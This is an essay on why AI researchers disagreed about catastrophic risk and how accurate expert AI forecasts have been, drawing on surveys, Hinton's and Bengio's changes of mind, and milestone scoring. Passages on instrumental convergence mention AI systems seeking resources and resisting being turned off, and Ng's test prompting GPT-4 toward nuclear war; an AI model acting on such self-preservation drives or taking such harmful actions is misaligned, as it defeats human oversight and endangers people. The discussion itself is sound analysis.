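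A Pew Research Center poll also suggests that technical knowledge only partly explains experts' views of AI. Among the AI experts polled, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, according to WSOC-TV's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts* (2025). The question was about AI's overall effects, not catastrophe, but male and female experts seem unlikely to differ that much in what they know about how the systems fail.

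### Whether skeptics knew the arguments

Perhaps the skeptics understood their systems well but had never studied the case for concern. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking experts how well they knew certain terms and how far they agreed with nine statements. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

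Nearly all of them knew the basic vocabulary of machine learning. But 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the term. It refers to Bostrom's idea that machines with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being turned off. A decade after his book, most of these experts could not claim to have examined and rejected his main argument under its usual name.

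They may have known the idea without knowing its name, since 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. People familiar with the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, were less likely than the rest to agree that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI (15% compared with 41%).

Field suggests that much skepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The ten or so safety researchers, who know the terms from their work and are worried, could produce part of the correlation by themselves. People who are already worried also have more reason to read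 about the subject.

Field also ran an experiment that could have settled the direction of cause and effect. Participants read one of four randomly assigned passages, including Russell's summary of the case for concern and a magazine article that did not mention human-level AI or threats to humanity. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but Field detected no difference between the passages. This is only weak evidence against the idea that explaining the arguments would change skeptics' minds, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it.

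Some of Field's results support the reporters' picture of practical skeptics and theoretical worriers. The safety researchers knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. They were also much more inclined to believe that existing methods could produce human-level AI or better. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry.

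But researchers who doubted existing methods were not always indifferent to the risk. In the whole sample, 42% agreed that such AI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These figures add up to 119%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both.

### Hinton's change of mind

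The second prediction is about whether skeptics changed their minds as the systems improved. Hinton and Bengio, two of the most famous deep-learning researchers, publicly changed theirs in 2023.

Hinton had never been a skeptic about the danger. When he told Bostrom in 2015 that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070", he added that he was in "the camp that is hopeless", because he thought political systems would use it to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why he did the research, then. According to The New Yorker, Hinton answered that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". The distant date may have made his fears easier to live with, but he did not see it as justifying the work.

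In May 2023 Hinton left Google so he could speak freely. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and that he now thought they were very close to it. In AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, he recalled believing that this was 30 to 50 years away or even longer. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*. By February 2024 he was saying that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years would be a reasonable figure to give governments.

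One of Hinton's reasons was that large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text, could learn a new task from a few examples. Neural networks had long been thought to learn slowly compared with the brain. By his figures, these models had at most a trillion connections and the brain had 100 trillion, yet GPT-4, which OpenAI released that spring, held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He therefore suspected that GPT-4 had a much better learning algorithm than people do. In 2015, Ng had concluded from translation programs that the human algorithm was very different, and by implication better. But Ng was comparing the number of examples used in learning, not the number of connections. GPT-4 had also been trained on far more text than a person can read, so Hinton's figures don't address Ng's point about data.

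Hinton's other main reason had nothing to do with brittleness. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports his remark that many copies of a model can run on different computers and share whatever any of them learns. A person who knows quantum mechanics has to teach it to someone else slowly and painfully. But engineers could already copy a trained network from one machine to another in 2015, and Hinton knew this as well as anyone. He seems to have drawn a new conclusion from a fact he had known for years. If so, a practitioner can know the relevant facts about a system long before seeing what they imply.

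### Bengio's account of his own skepticism

Bengio explained his earlier views at much greater length in August 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were "so incompetent relative to humans that it was difficult to feel a threat". He also expected human-level AI to work quite differently from current methods, so he found it hard to see how anyone could design safeguards for it in advance.

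This is the best direct support for the evidential explanation, and his 2023 account matches what he said at the time. In 2016 he called the machines "still so stupid". In 2018 he said that scenarios of runaway self-improvement were "not compatible with how we build AI right now", a remark collected in AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found cases where it wrote incoherently, and took them as a sign that it was still far from deliberate reasoning, which he calls "system 2" ability. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it usually performed, and he realized that the best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then reasoned visibly better, although he thought its designers had probably only used more computing power and more or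 better data. Bengio had published arguments that reasoning needed extra ingredients, and for over two years he had been working on a method that might supply them. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems.

So Bengio's view shifted as the failures became rarer, which is what the evidential explanation predicts. His search for failures also shows how knowledge of brittleness can keep experts from changing their minds, because they know where to look for mistakes and can nearly always find some. If Bengio had stopped looking after the first few days, his expertise would have reinforced what he already thought.

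His account also suggests that the arguments about risk were not what had kept him from worrying. He had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its case intellectually, but he still believed that AI research was on a good course. He says the threat didn't *feel* real because his systems were so incompetent. Someone who feels this way may sincerely tell reporters that the systems are too limited to worry about, without ever having worked out whether their limits justify his calm.

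In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) put more weight on his family. He said he had known some of the arguments from books and conversations but did not take them seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He credited love, not fear, with making him change. The two accounts are compatible, because the danger would fall within a grandchild's youth only if the timeline is short. But the grandchild was 20 months old in August 2023, and so was born less than a year before ChatGPT came out. The two events were so close together that even Bengio cannot be sure what effect either would have had alone.

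### LeCun and Ng keep their conclusions

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Bengio. He saw the same systems improve and did not change his mind. In 2018 he said that the desire to take over the world was correlated with testosterone, not intelligence. In March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, he called the problem of making AI do what its users want "ridiculously overblown". That spring he said that the smartest people are not usually the ones who dominate others.

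None of these arguments involves brittleness. In LeCun's view, even a machine that never made a mistake would not want to rule anyone. He therefore had no reason to change his opinion of the danger when failures became less common, and the fact that he didn't change it is not a sign of bad faith. The second prediction applies only to people who, like Bengio, were unworried because of the failures.

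LeCun has also kept his view of what AI can do. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that existing systems were less intelligent than a cat and lacked lasting memory, planning and an understanding of the physical world. He left Meta, Facebook's parent company, at the end of 2025 and founded a company to build "world models", systems that learn how their surroundings behave. He still thinks language models lack something essential, however large they become.

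It is hard to say what would refute such a belief. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, predicted that computers would not be able to describe the content of an image without another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later, Google announced a network that captioned images. When Khatchadourian asked about it, Poggio replied that the network only made automatic associations between objects and words and did not understand what it saw. He then admitted that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he was wrong, and asked, "How do you decide?" A researcher who thinks the systems lack understanding can watch them master one task after another without changing his mind. He may be right not to change it, since people have often overestimated how much intelligence a task requires, but his view is then no longer based on how often the systems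 fail.

Ng kept his conclusion and changed his reasons. In 2015 he had said that the software was too limited to become dangerous. In December 2023 he wrote in his newsletter that he had tried to get GPT-4 to kill everyone. He gave it a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions and pointed out that people cause most of them. It never used the command, and suggested measures such as a publicity campaign instead. He took this as evidence that models had become capable enough to know that they should avoid doing harm. So his reassurance now depended on how well the systems worked. New evidence may have supported an old belief, but it is also what one would expect if the belief had never depended much on the systems' limits. (He remains doubtful that general intelligence is near. In January 2026 he proposed a test for it, in which a computer would have to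 do several days of ordinary work as well as a skilled professional.)

For Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and a persistent critic of deep learning, the unreliability of AI systems seems to have been itself a reason for concern. In 2018 he noted that robots had just learned to open doors and said "that's about where they are in development". But he was already worried that year that people were giving more and more power to machines that no one knew how to secure. In March 2023 he signed the same letter as Bengio.

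### Money, students and self-image

In early 2015 Bengio gave a reason to dislike the warnings that didn't depend on whether they were true. He told Popular Science that people in his field worried about "fear-mongering", which, in the magazine's paraphrase, might confuse the public and turn away investors and students. He added that some "crazy people" who believed the claims might attack researchers.

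The remark hardly favors either explanation. A researcher who cares mainly about funding will complain about alarm that drives investors away, but so will one who has honestly concluded that the alarm is baseless, since he sees the field losing investment for no good reason.

Financial interest does not explain the skeptics' argument very well either. Facebook was hiring leading researchers for a new AI laboratory, and as many as 170 startups were working on AI. People selling AI would want the public to believe that it is powerful and safe. Saying that AI is not dangerous serves that purpose, but saying that it is centuries away from human ability is unlikely to help sell it. Skeptics and worried researchers also worked for the same company. Hinton and Legg were both at Google, and DeepMind's founders had joined on the condition that Google set up an ethics board for AI.

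Employment did affect what people said in public, at least later. Hinton said in 2023 that he had not wanted to criticize Google or other companies until he resigned. His statement concerns his silence about companies in the months before he left. It doesn't show what he believed in 2015, when he gave Bostrom his bleak opinion in front of a reporter.

Fear of another AI winter is a better candidate for the real reason behind the skepticism. Disappointed investors helped cause the earlier collapses, so a researcher who remembers them has a motive to tell the public that human-level AI is far off. LeCun spoke in 2014 about waves of optimism followed by a backlash. But the history of AI winters is also evidence about how hard AI is, so remembering it can give a researcher an honest reason for skepticism as well as a motive to express it. The interviews contain no evidence that distinguishes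 the two.

Researchers' concern for their reputations probably distorted the public record more than it distorted their private beliefs. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that cranks had traditionally occupied the subject and that academics did not want to be mistaken for "flaky, crackpot" people. In a passage that Slate Star Codex reproduced, Russell wrote that senior researchers who had never shown concern in public were privately starting to take the issue very seriously. Russell wanted such allies and may have exaggerated. But if he was right, worried researchers were harder for reporters to find than calm ones, and Sofge could have quoted each of his interviewees accurately and still misjudged the field.

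Bengio thought the deepest pressure on researchers came from their wish to think well of themselves. He wrote in 2023 that people want to believe their work is good, so they find it painful to suspect that it might be very destructive, and they look for reassuring arguments. He said that he had himself been "somehow looking the other way". His account is credible evidence about his own thinking, but he is guessing when he suggests that similar biases help explain why his colleagues disagree. He warned that people on both sides, including himself, could have such biases.

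Researchers who spoke against their own interests offer some evidence about motive. Hinton gave up his position and said that part of him regretted his life's work, but he was 75 and left partly because of his age, so he sacrificed less than a younger man would have. Bengio had to question a career that began in 1986, though he also gained a prominent new role leading the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries support. Their reversals make it less likely that comfort alone determines what eminent researchers believe, but they can't show why LeCun, Ng or anyone else believed what they did.

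### The motives of those who warned

The people who warned about AI risk had interests too. Musk's $10 million went to researchers who applied to study AI safety, and Bostrom's institute, which helped to evaluate the applications, was about to receive $1.5 million from Musk for a new unit. These sums are small compared with the $400 million that Google reportedly paid for DeepMind, but they could make a large difference to an academic institute. In October 2023 Ng accused some large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to get laws passed that would burden their open-source competitors. His accusation has the same weakness as the one against the skeptics, because identifying who would benefit from a belief is not enough to show why anyone holds it.

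Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who are skeptical of claims about human-level AI, offer a less cynical explanation in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* (AI as Normal Technology). They argue that deep-learning researchers learned to expect too much from the history of their field. For decades other scientists told them what neural networks could not do, and they proved many of those scientists wrong. As a result, they tend to dismiss later objections as coming from uninformed outsiders who will soon be corrected. Their early commercial successes were in advertising and recommendations, where mistakes did little harm, so they also got used to calling a problem solved once a system did well on a standard test.

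If this is right, habit should have made the veterans of deep learning too hopeful. But Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had lived through more of that history than almost anyone, and in 2015 all three were cautious about the pace of progress. One could answer that they had instead learned to distrust outsiders, and that Musk and Hawking were outsiders too. But then the same habit explains both too much hope and too much doubt, so we can't use it to tell which researchers were biased.

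Narayanan and Kapoor also declined to argue with people who thought existing networks would reach human-level AI with only better hardware. Bengio thought GPT-4's makers had probably added computing power and data but no new principle. His judgment gave that belief more support than Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged.

### Expectations inside an AI company in 2026

In 2015 reporters contrasted excitable outsiders with the calm people who built the systems. By 2026 the contrast had reversed, at least at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys of the company's staff and the American public, and found that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

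NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that Morning Consult polled 10,980 adults in August and that 1,334 staff answered an internal survey the same month. On average, the staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while American workers expected 28%. The public's view was not fixed, since a second poll in September put its figure for a Nobel-level discovery at 44%.

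About a quarter of Anthropic staff and a similar share of the public thought that AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an article on the Italian site TecnoAndroid. But about 90% of staff expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. As in 2015, people could agree about what the technology could do but disagree sharply about what would come next.

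TecnoAndroid's writer reasons that if privileged access to AI explained the gap, the groups should also disagree about the present, but this doesn't quite follow. An employee who has watched several generations of models improve knows something about the rate of progress even if she agrees with everyone else about the latest one. *Anthropic 内部调查*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, notes that staff also have bigger budgets for AI tools and can often try models before their release.

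General technical knowledge explains little of the gap. Americans who worked in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 33% of their work by 2030, only slightly more than other workers did. Even the regular AI users among them said 40%. Something particular to the company or to the people who join it made Anthropic's staff so different. Someone who expects AI to change the world soon is more likely to apply for a job there, and the company's value depends on how much people expect from its products.

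Sacher and colleagues asked about abilities and the economy rather than catastrophe, so the high expectations they found don't show that respondents were afraid of AI. Some evidence suggests that high expectations and fear can go together. Davis, in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a team leader at Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Hubinger was supporting a former employee who had made a similar statement. Two people's statements can't show how common this view is, but both people had built AI for a living, and in 2015 that experience was supposed to keep people from worrying.

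The selection effects that complicate these results also apply to the skeptics of 2015. LeCun's company now depends on his belief that language models lack something essential, but he held that belief long before he founded it. People choose employers and research programs partly based on what they already believe, so a match between someone's opinions and interests does not show which came first. Readers can at least check the staff survey's answers at the end of 2030, by seeing whether AI has made a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

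## How accurate were practitioners' forecasts?

Practitioners have been predicting when AI will reach various abilities for decades. Their forecasts of what machines would do within a few years were fairly accurate on average. Most of the dates they gave for human-level AI have not yet arrived, so the best available evidence of those forecasts' accuracy is whether they agree with each other and how they have changed.

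### Misses in both directions

Poggio predicted that computers would need at least twenty more years of research before they could describe images. He was proved wrong within a month, when Google announced its captioning network. He objected that the network did not understand the images. That may have been right, but his forecast was only about describing them.

Hinton has also been wrong in the other direction, expecting change too soon. In 2016, a year after he told Bostrom to expect AI "no sooner than 2070", he predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. The profession is still growing, and in June 2026 he called the prediction "way early", according to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). He explained that hospitals did more scans when AI made them cheaper to interpret, and that he had based his idea of the job on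 one former student, who disliked people and spent all his time reading scans. His prediction was much more accurate about the technology than about the profession, since US regulators have now approved about a hundred AI systems that interpret scans.

In 2011, before deep learning won the ImageNet contest, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and gave it even odds of arriving by 2028. Whether he was right depends on the definition of human-level AI, and most experts polled in 2026 thought it was still many years away. But someone who planned around Legg's date would have been much less surprised by the AI of 2026 than someone who planned around Ng's "hundreds of years".

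Richard Sutton, a reinforcement-learning researcher, told Khatchadourian there was a 25% chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2030 and a 10% chance that it never would. No single outcome can prove these odds right or wrong, but they are more useful than a date because they show how unsure he was.

Famous cases like these are a biased sample, so larger collections of forecasts are better evidence.

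### Collections of forecasts before 2016

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. They could not tell the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or recent predictions from old ones that had already failed. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. This is evidence against trusting the experts' predictions, though people who publish a date may be unusually sure of themselves.

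A survey can also reach people who would never publish a prediction. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom polled four groups, including the hundred most-cited authors in AI, and 170 of 549 people replied (31%). The median date they gave for a 50% chance of human-level AI was between 2040 and 2050. Khatchadourian, who gave the date as 2050, called such surveys unscientific. Two of the four groups had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on general AI, so they probably took the idea more seriously than most researchers did.

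Even so, the skeptics of 2015 look unusual next to the poll's respondents. The typical respondent thought human-level AI might well arrive within forty years, while a reader of the magazine interviews might have thought that AI researchers generally expected it to take centuries.

### The median date since 2016

AI Impacts has run the same survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is stricter than the one most other surveys use for human-level AI. AI Impacts also asks separately when machines could fully automate every occupation.

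| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 700 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the four dates for tasks and the details of the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster also rose, from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the latest survey. In a related 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. But Zhang's team changed the definition of human-level AI, so much of their data is not directly comparable, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress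 in AI* (2022).

Over eight years, practitioners' forecasts of the time until machines can do every task fell from 45 years to 18. The biggest change came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The direction of these changes suggests that the early dates were too late. A good forecaster will often revise a date but should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because a forecaster who expected the date to move earlier would move it immediately. The median for tasks moved earlier three times in a row. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four, so the pattern alone is weak evidence, but a twelve-year jump in fourteen months is hard to attribute to chance. Part of the change may come from asking different people, since AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues in 2023,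 up from two in 2022.

Most researchers ignored the invitations, so those who answered may not have been typical. To address this in 2023, Grace and her colleagues wrote to every author they could reach, left the topic out of the invitation and paid people to take part (Grace 2025, *FAQ*). She notes that a similar survey by another team had a response rate of only 4%. Portfolio reports that the surveys also probably include too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names. The steps taken in 2023 can't fix this. In 2026, staff at one such company, Anthropic, expected much faster progress than the public did, so having too few of these researchers may have made the median date too late.

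### Tasks and occupations

In 2016, researchers' forecasts depended heavily on how AI Impacts worded the question. Researchers asked when machines would outperform human workers at all tasks gave even odds by 2061, while those asked about all occupations gave even odds by 2138, 77 years later. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups were alike and the wording must have caused almost all of the difference.

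The two answers are also in the wrong order. Every occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job that way. The date for tasks therefore can't be earlier than the date for occupations, yet it was earlier in all four surveys. By 2024 the gap had shrunk to 56 years.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports raw median answers of 40 years for tasks and 90 years for occupations. The difference was even larger among respondents asked to estimate the chance of success within twenty years, who gave 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations.

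One possible reason is that people who received the question about occupations had to think about particular jobs first. Their median estimates for even odds of automation were 10 years for truck drivers, 13.5 for shop assistants, 30 for surgeons and 50 for AI researchers. They then named the job they thought machines would take over last, and gave it 100 years. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. But thinking about a particular job doesn't necessarily make a forecast more accurate. Hinton did so when he made his forecast about radiologists, and he misunderstood what their job involved.

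A smaller difference in wording also changed the answers. When AI Impacts asked researchers for the year in which the chance of human-level AI would reach 50%, the median answer was 40 years away. When it asked other researchers for the chance of human-level AI within 40 years, the median answer was 30%.

Most respondents in 2016 probably had no settled view about human-level AI and worked out a date on the spot, since people with a settled view don't change it by decades when someone rephrases the question. Their forecasts also varied with where they had studied. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI in about 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in about 74, although both groups knew the same networks and the same failures. Yet more than half of the respondents who were asked thought that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher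 about the date.

AI Impacts also asked researchers what people misunderstood when they worried about AI. Of the 74 who answered, 13 wrote that people underestimated how far away general AI was at the current rate of progress, and only two wrote that people overestimated it. The median forecast date has since moved 19 years earlier, which is closer to the minority's view.

The range of answers matters more to the skeptics' argument than any one date. Even in the version of the question that drew later dates, researchers did not say human-level AI was eons away. In the version about tasks, the median researcher gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years, by 2031.

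### Thirty-two milestones

The 2016 survey also contained forecasts that people can already check. AI Impacts asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry as well as a shop employee or writing simple programs in Python. For each one, researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. These forecasts were much more specific than anything the panel Yudkowsky questioned had offered about the next two years.

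In February 2023, Levermore (2023) compared the researchers' forecasts for five and a half years after the survey with what AI had publicly achieved after six and a half. He allowed the extra year because AI Impacts had counted a milestone as feasible if a leading laboratory could reach it in less than a year. By his estimate, the researchers had expected about nine milestones, and AI had reached ten.

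He also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of how accurate a set of probabilities is. For a single forecast,

penalty = (p − o)²

The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33.

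The table sorts the milestones by the probability that the median researcher had given them, using Levermore's list of forecasts and results.

| Probability researchers gave | Milestones | Reached by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

Levermore rounded each probability to 10%, 50% or 90%, usually downward. The score is then

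(4 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 + 14 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.21

A second version of the analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), gives 0.19. Levermore then tested whether the researchers had been too cautious or too bold overall. When he multiplied or divided every predicted wait by 1.5, the score worsened, rising to between 0.26 and 0.29. So the researchers had judged the general pace of the next few years about right.

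The researchers were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who knew nothing about AI but gave every milestone a 30% chance would have scored 0.215, hardly worse than the researchers. Levermore was more impressed, because the researchers' score worsened to 0.31 when he shuffled their forecasts among the milestones. But shuffling attaches confident forecasts to the wrong events, so it should score worse than giving every milestone the same chance.

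The researchers got the total right partly because their errors cancelled out. Six milestones they had given less than even odds were reached, and these account for over 70% of the total penalty. Four of the six involved writing answers, explanations or computer code. Four milestones they had given at least even odds were not reached: winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in twenty minutes, and folding laundry. Practitioners in 2016 thus expected too little of language systems and too much of game-playing systems and robots. One of their mistakes was expecting machines to learn quickly from little experience, which was where the Atari-playing systems of 2015 had been weakest.

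Levermore had to judge what counted as success, and he thought the true number of milestones reached could be between 7 and 15. For example, he counted the goal of beating professional testers at every Atari game as unmet, although a DeepMind system had done so at 57 games by 2020. Some milestones, such as building an unbeatable Angry Birds player, may also have been feasible but never attempted because few companies would benefit from them.

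The list will soon provide a harder test of the forecasts, because the median researcher gave 28 of the 32 milestones at least even odds of being reached by 2026. The four exceptions were deciphering a newly discovered language, winning the Putnam mathematics contest for students, writing a bestseller, and routinely proving new theorems that top journals would publish.

### How forecasters missed the progress in mathematics

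Researchers greatly underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. In 2016 the median researcher gave machines a 10% chance of producing publishable theorems by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2066. Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. The milestone also required machines to choose the theorems themselves, so AI may not have met it in full. But machines were proving new results about forty years before 2066.

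More recent forecasters had much less excuse for their errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. In December 2024, the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. A year later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

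The panel had not ruled this out. Its 60% chance by 2040 works out to about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. But the same experts and their colleagues also underestimated progress on easier mathematics, so bad luck with one problem is not a good explanation.

Todd, a writer on AI who was on the panel, was also badly wrong. He had given a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027. He says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. That is a version of the skeptics' argument that success on a narrow test does not necessarily lead to more general ability, but in mathematics the gap was small. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the result. He did so in July 2025, and Marcus, the critic of deep learning, called his forecast "pure fantasy".

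### What enthusiasts expected of 2025

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom followed a newsletter and social media account about AI. Almost three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and revenue were as follows.

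| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer chores (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
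| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These are good forecasts for tests on which scores rose so much in a year, though OpenAI's o3 model had already reached 24% on FrontierMath when some people answered. The group's worst forecasts were for revenue. It predicted only about half of what the three companies were earning, even though it expected faster progress than almost anyone. It overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to call computers and technology the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

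Their short-range accuracy had very little to do with their long-range views. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 made one-year forecasts about as accurate as those of people who expected it later. One reason, according to Epoch AI's report, is that two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how much those tests have to do with human-level AI. An excellent record on one-year forecasts may therefore not make someone's thirty-year forecasts reliable.

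### Practitioners, superforecasters and the public

Whether practitioners deserve special trust depends on how their forecasts compare with other people's. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and some 1,400 members of the public. Superforecasters have an outstanding record of predicting political and other world events. The experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, so they are not all practitioners.

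Todd compared these groups' forecasts with about 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress, with superforecasters and the public furthest off and AI experts somewhat closer. Most panel members expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert three hours. AI reached that level in April. Todd himself had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most people's forecasts, but the best score had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it passed $100 billion in July.

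Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that someone who heard them promise something in six months and expected it in six to eighteen would have forecast well. Discounting their forecasts heavily because they had products to sell would have been reasonable in 2015, but it was unwise in 2025, when they also had an early view of what their next models could do.

Most forecasters were right about the wider economy. They expected no large effects on employment or total output by 2026, and there were none.

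Todd's ranking rests on a short period in which progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast. Anyone who expected the old trend to continue would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together, so these misses are closer to one mistake than to a dozen. If progress had slowed instead, the cautious superforecasters might have ranked first. Todd also chose which forecasts to review, although he included his own failures.

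The superforecasters have since moved closer to the experts. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked people to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards rate 7 and the rise of humans rates 10. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice as much as the experts', which rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

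By 2026, superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than experts did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the public said 2037. For AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, the experts' median was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

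Those two dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' even-odds date would be roughly 2057. Oddly, this is later than 2042, the date AI Impacts' respondents gave for machines that do every task better than people, including physical ones. The two surveys asked different people, but the wording may also matter. The institute's question mentions occupations, and questions about occupations have produced later dates since 2016.

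The institute's short-range forecasts also soon began to look too low. Its panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the best measured AI could handle tasks of about 1.5 hours. The experts expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

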